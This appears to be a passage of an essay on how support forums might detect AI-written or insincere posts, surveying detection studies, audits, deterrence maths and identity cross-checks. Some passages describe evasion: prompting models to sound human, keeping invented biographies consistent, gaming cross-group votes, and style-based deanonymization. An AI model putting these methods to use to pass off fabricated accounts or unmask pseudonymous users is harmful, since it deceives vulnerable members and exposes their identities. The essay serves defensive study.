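*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) tested whether members of a support forum are well placed to spot an outsider's imitation. The study's 252 participants, all in the UK, each read three replies to questions about either diabetes or back pain and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. The human replies came from verified doctors on Reddit, and the AI replies came from GPT-3.5. About half of the participants had the condition or lived with someone who did, and about half had first practised on three other replies with feedback and tips.

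On average, participants judged 1.42 of the three replies correctly for diabetes and 2.02 for back pain, compared with the 1.5 expected from guessing. Neither experience of the condition nor the training made a detectable difference. Many participants took warmth as a human trait, and one praised "a closeness and a certain intimacy" in an AI-written reply. However, the participants came from a survey website and did not know one another as forum members do, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

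In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues used newer models and a more common situation, in which an LLM revises a person's draft. They showed 214 LinkedIn users four posts each: one original from before 2020 and three that an LLM had revised. Participants were right in 49.1% of their 856 judgments, wrong in 37.7%, and answered "don't know" in the rest.

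Those figures slightly understate how well the participants did. When they did choose, they said an AI had altered half of the revised posts but only a quarter of the originals, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Telling the LLM not to sound like AI didn't make its revisions harder to detect. Participants recognised 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% when the prompt was simply to refine the post.

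Professional expertise doesn't seem to help much either. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which eight spine surgeons could not tell who had written applicants' personal statements, and another in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish an AI's advice from an expert's.

Practice at spotting AI has mixed results. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge images and videos together. On 285 posts for which the submitter knew the answer, the community's combined verdict was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "real". The community wrongly flagged 55 real items and missed 24 AI-generated ones. Over the year, members grew more suspicious and became more likely to flag real items, but their overall accuracy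 did not improve.

Writing with LLMs often seems to prepare people better for recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had five frequent users read 300 articles, half of them AI-written. Their majority vote was wrong about only one. But the group was small and carefully chosen. The researchers found one excellent reader among the first five people they tested, then recruited four more with a similar background. One of these experts recognised 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none when o1-pro was instructed to sound human.

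In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave ten LLMs more than 36,000 documents, one at a time, and asked each who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The best models identified who had written the prose about as accurately as Pangram.

| Who judged | What they judged | AI items recognised | Human or real items flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
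| LinkedIn users (Joos and colleagues) | Posts that an LLM had revised | 43% | 22% |
| r/RealOrAI (Elmas) | Images and videos | 80% | 33% |
| People who don't write with LLMs (Russell and colleagues) | GPT-4o articles | 57% | 52% |
| People who often write with LLMs, on average (Russell and colleagues) | GPT-4o articles | 93% | 3–4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | Fully AI-written documents of many kinds | 97% | 0.01% |

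The rows aren't directly comparable, because a revised post is harder to recognise than an article that an LLM wrote from scratch. Some software is also less accurate than this. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), some detectors did only modestly better than chance at separating AI-rewritten abstracts from the originals.

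Still, an operator who only wants to know whether an AI wrote a text has little reason to ask people. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so having five readers check 1,000 articles would cost $10,000. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 for 1,000 documents in the experiment by Desai and colleagues.

### Machine-written doesn't mean insincere

A perfect AI detector would flag the payroll worker's true account of burnout if an LLM had tidied it, but would pass the invented car park scene if its author had written it without an LLM.

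People can also be better at judging whether content is true than whether AI wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of true AI-written content 44.6% of the time and recognised that it was true 65.8% of the time. For false AI-written content, the figures were 58.6% for origin and 75.1% for falsehood. Readers can check public claims against what they already know, but they can't do that with a stranger's account of a breakdown.

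An LLM can make a text more convincing by adding an idea the author never had. In one of their prompts, Joos and colleagues told the model to insert an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers couldn't see where the idea came from, and they rated these posts 0.23 points more trustworthy, on a five-point scale, than posts the model had only refined. The increase over the human originals wasn't significant.

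Detecting AI ideas would be closer to what a support forum needs, because a personal story whose events came from a model is probably invented. Desai and colleagues tested this with stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of the stories, but Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. Neither could catch someone who makes up a story without AI, since those ideas are human.

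### Where reviewers' time should go

Moderators can't read everything carefully. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judging news items became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 judgments but less accurate after about 30, as they increasingly answered "fake". Few participants can have reached 30, since 1,054 people made only 2,318 judgments in total. Still, moderators who read hundreds of posts a week could plausibly become tired and suspicious too.

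A random audit gives an operator a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the classifier. Suppose a moderator reads 100 randomly chosen posts that passed, without seeing their scores, and finds that 40 have little substance. The share among all passed posts is then probably between 30% and 50%. The moderator should also read some rejected posts. In the example of a forum whose judge rejects 760 posts a month, 40 of them good, a random sample of 100 rejected posts would include about five good ones. An audit can help assess depth, which a careful reader can partly recognise, but not sincerity.

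Posts that score near the pass mark should also get a second review, because small differences in style can change their verdicts. But an operator who reviews only those posts will miss the most successful imitations. The invented car park post scored 14 out of 15, so a moderator who read only posts scoring between 9 and 11 would miss it.

Whether to review every case depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the earlier example, a third of the posts that passed weren't good. If each pass earned $50, the forum would waste about $17 per payment on average. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each post, at $24 an hour, would cost $2 per post and save $10 by catching 60% of the mistakes, ignoring any good posts the reviewer wrongly refused. If passing only moved a post up the page, the same review would hardly be worth the money. Bans also deserve review, because a wrong one can remove a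 good writer from the forum.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models the choice more generally. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or verify it at a cost $c$. The author's reputation gives the probability $\rho$ that the paper is correct. Using a correct result is worth $V$ and using a wrong one does damage $D$. Verifying is the best choice when

$$\frac{c}{V} < \rho < 1 - \frac{c}{D}$$

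If $V$ is 1, $D$ is 2 and $c$ is 0.2, the reader should verify papers with a 20% to 90% chance of being correct. When easier writing brings in more papers and the time for checking stays the same, each check uses scarcer time, so $c$ rises. At 0.5, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%. Readers then ignore more papers from newcomers and trust more papers from established authors without checking. Random audits should therefore include trusted members, who might otherwise learn that nobody reads their posts closely. Kuhle's model also has a hopeful case, in which AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing and the range widens again.

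### Can audits deter imitation?

Audits can also discourage people from trying. Suppose that a forum pays $G$ for a post that passes its judge, audits a share $a$ of those posts before paying, and detects an imitation with probability $d$ when it audits one. An author who is caught gets no payment and also loses $L$, such as a valued account. If the text itself costs nothing, imitation pays when

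$$(1 - ad)\,G > ad\,L$$

With a prize of $50, an audit rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%, the forum catches 6% of imitations, so an imitator can expect to receive $47. A long-standing member whose account is worth $1,000 to them would also expect to lose $60, so imitation isn't worth the risk. Someone using a disposable account that cost $1 would expect to lose only 6 cents.

Auditing every post wouldn't solve this, because the forum would still miss 40% of the imitations. The owner of the disposable account would expect to receive $20 and lose 60 cents. The forum could demand a deposit and keep it if it detects an imitation. The deposit would have to exceed $33 if the forum audited every post and $783 if it audited a tenth of them. Honest newcomers would have to pay the deposit too.

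A large penalty also hurts people whom reviewers wrongly accuse. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, interviewers correctly identified 70.7% of innocent suspects but only 39.7% of guilty ones, mostly because they tended to believe people. If equally accurate moderators audited 100 posts, of which 90 were sincere and ten were performed, they would catch about four performed posts and wrongly flag about 26 sincere ones. Severe penalties should therefore require proof, such as text copied from another person's post, rather than a reviewer's impression.

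### A proposal to ignore the writing

If polished prose is no longer evidence of good work, reviewers could stop grading it, as *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes for scientific papers. Researchers would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. Human reviewers would read the brief and decide whether the research is worthwhile, the approach is convincing, and the likely gains justify the effort. AI models would check the appendix by recomputing its statistics, rerunning its code and querying its data again, then give the reviewers a checklist of the results. A paper would have to pass both stages.

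One objection is that this would reward an attractive pitch while nobody reads the methods. Kostakos replies that an attractive brief will fail if the models can't trace its claims to a sound appendix, and that rerunning an analysis is a better check than a tired reviewer's skim. This is a good answer to careless work but a weaker one to fraud, because rerunning an analysis on invented data will reproduce the invented result.

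Another objection is that "worthwhile" is a matter of taste. Kostakos accepts this but argues that reviewers already judge by taste and call it a judgment of soundness, so making the taste explicit would let others contest it. Kostakos leaves open how many people should read each brief and who would audit the models that check the appendix.

An LLM can still write a brief with 1,500 persuasive words about why a project matters. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, assertive claims of novelty raised LLM reviewers' ratings. Human reviewers may resist such claims better, but Kostakos presents the proposal as a provocation and offers no experiment. The proposal would also be hard to adapt to a support forum. Moderators could ask whether a post contains anything another member could use, but a sincere account of burnout has no equivalent of the appendix that software reruns, unless the member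 submits medical records.

### Does the author's history fit?

A behavioural cross-check compares a text's score with evidence from outside the text. The author's earlier posts are the most convenient source. If a user describes crying in the office car park last Tuesday but posted about a holiday abroad that day, a moderator has reason to question the story.

The history can also show whether the same person is still writing. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, given only the comment. If people's writing is that distinctive, software could probably detect when somebody buys an old account and starts posting from it. That would be evidence of who wrote a post, but it wouldn't show whether the writer meant it.

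An adversary can prepare for this check by starting early. An LLM can keep an invented biography consistent for months, which is about how long the accounts with invented traumas lasted on r/changemyview. Honest people also contradict themselves, so a mismatch should lead to a question rather than a penalty.

People seldom look for outside evidence unless somebody prompts them. On r/RealOrAI, Elmas found that only 4% of the comments that gave reasons traced an image or video to its source, while about 70% discussed how it looked or sounded. Source tracing appeared about four times as often in the automated summaries of each discussion, which suggests that a few members found useful evidence that most had not looked for.

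### Unexpected questions

Follow-up questions test whether an author can supply details that weren't in the original text. They should work best when an author who made the text up hasn't prepared for them.

Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested the technique with 120 students. Half carried out an errand across a university campus, and half only pretended to have done it. Ten trained interviewers then asked each student five general questions followed by five of one kind:

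| Last five questions | Truth-tellers recognised | Liars recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general questions | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| How the student planned the errand | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Details of place and time | 75% | 55% | 65% |

With 40 interviews, the 65% result was not significantly better than chance. Other people who later read the transcripts judged them more accurately when the interviews included unexpected questions. Their task is closer to a forum moderator's, since they could read the answers without also running the interview.

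The liars also used more emotional words than the truth-tellers (2.4% of their words compared with 1.9%), the opposite of what Parkhouse and Ormerod had expected. Lying about an errand is very different from inventing a breakdown, but the result is another reason not to treat emotional language as a sign of sincerity.

Other evidence is mixed. Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, had students plan either to install presentation software on a university computer or to install a virus and hide the plan behind a cover story. The liars' answers were as detailed and plausible as the truth-tellers', even when the questions were unexpected. Parkhouse and Ormerod also describe a dispute over a pooled analysis that put accuracy at 71% for a group of interview methods that includes asking unexpected questions. Critics separated the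 results and found that people's judgments were right 62% of the time and statistical classification of the transcripts 78%.

All of these interviewees had to answer immediately. A forum member who gets a written question can take an hour to reply, or get a convincing answer from an LLM in seconds. A live conversation would make that harder. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a university exam in which a voice AI asks students follow-up questions about their own work. This is a sensible way to test whether someone understands an argument they submitted. It is less suitable for testing sincerity, since a good liar may describe an invented breakdown more fluently than a distressed person describes a real one.

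### Conduct that costs something

An operator could also look at what members put time or effort into. For example, a member who really wants to help others recover might spend an hour a week answering newcomers, even though those answers win no prizes.

The laboratory game by Számadó and colleagues suggested that a cost is useful mainly when it falls harder on people who send a false signal. A flat $10 membership fee is therefore a weak test of sincerity. It would reduce the number of disposable accounts, but a performer who expects to win $50 would pay it, and someone who has lost their income to burnout might not.

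Volunteering is a better test as long as it takes more effort for a performer than for a sincere member. Written answers no longer meet that condition, because an LLM can produce a hundred in the time a sincere member takes to write one. Running a weekly call would be harder to fake, but requiring it would also exclude many sincere people. The game supports the principle but provides little evidence of how well any of these checks would work on a forum.

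### Approval from people who usually disagree

Votes are evidence of how readers reacted, but a group of friends can promote one another's posts. An operator can make this harder by giving more weight to approval from people who usually disagree. For example, Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, shows a note when people who have disagreed in earlier ratings agree that it is helpful.

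A simple version would sort members into two groups by their past votes and score each post by the number of votes it gets from the group that liked it less. A post with 40 votes from one group and 2 from the other would score 2, while one with 12 and 10 would score 10. To fake a high score, someone would need accounts in both groups, and each account would have to vote like a normal member for long enough to be sorted into one. This takes more work than buying 40 votes, but software can do most of it.

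Agreement across groups is better evidence that a post is fair or useful than that it is sincere, since people on both sides might be moved by the same invented story. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, an LLM predicted which posts both parties would value, so the trial didn't test whether real approval from both sides can expose mimicry.

### Later outcomes and the Deezer case

The best way to check a prediction is to compare it with the outcome. Freelancer.com has records of completed jobs to compare with proposals, and a forum could ask members, three months later, whether a featured post had helped them. These results come too late to stop an imitation, but the operator could use them to check whether the judge's scores still predict outcomes.

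An outcome is useful evidence only if the author can't easily fake it, as the music streaming service Deezer has found. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams.

Deezer removes tracks that it detects as AI-generated from its recommendations and keeps them out of its own playlists, so part of the low figure reflects its policy rather than listeners' judgement of the music. Fraud also distorts the figure as a measure of what people choose to play. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent, which means that somebody had manipulated the play count.

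If AI tracks had 2% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, real listening to AI tracks would make up 0.3% of all streams. A system that treated streams as proof of quality would have rewarded AI tracks mostly for fake listening. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated, which removes much of the reason to produce them.

Real listening isn't a reliable sign of what people want to support either. In a survey Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people couldn't distinguish two AI songs from a human one. According to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 74% of people who stream music think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, but Deezer's data show that 57% of its users have some. Those users may enjoy the songs, so the songs aren't necessarily bad. But an operator can't tell from what people play whether music is human-made.

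A forum that counts replies, thanks or return visits could also be gamed, because software can produce all of these from accounts that cost a dollar each. The counts are more informative when they include only accounts with an established record, but newcomers then have less influence.

### What the checks cost honest members

Checks on behaviour require information that people may have good reasons to withhold. Members of a burnout forum often use a pseudonym because they don't want an employer to find them. The technique that recognises a member's style can also reveal their identity. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. Desai and colleagues warn that deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models and that rewriting a text with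 AI gives only partial protection. A forum could compare a post with the same account's earlier posts without asking a model to name its author, and it should tell members that it does so.

Newcomers have no history to check. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the Reddit accounts that had not previously been active in the same community, so moderators can't use writing style to establish a newcomer's reputation. People may also hold a lack of reputation against someone whose work is good. Kuhle cites an experiment in which referees read a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior co-author. When the paper listed only the laureate, 23% of referees recommended rejecting it, compared with 48% when it was anonymous and 65% when it listed only the junior author. Moderators should therefore judge a post before they look at who wrote it.

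Suspicion also pressures people to reveal more about themselves. In the survey by Shulman and colleagues, 90.5% of participants wanted relevant personal or reputational details about whoever was giving them health advice. That is understandable, but someone inventing a story can easily make up a diagnosis, a former employer and a painful childhood. A sincere member has to disclose real details, and can't take them back if other forum members remain unconvinced.

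Most posts on a forum don't need proof, so the forum can keep its stricter checks for members who want a cash prize or a badge that marks their advice as trustworthy. A newcomer can then ask whether going back part time worked for anyone without first proving that they are ill.
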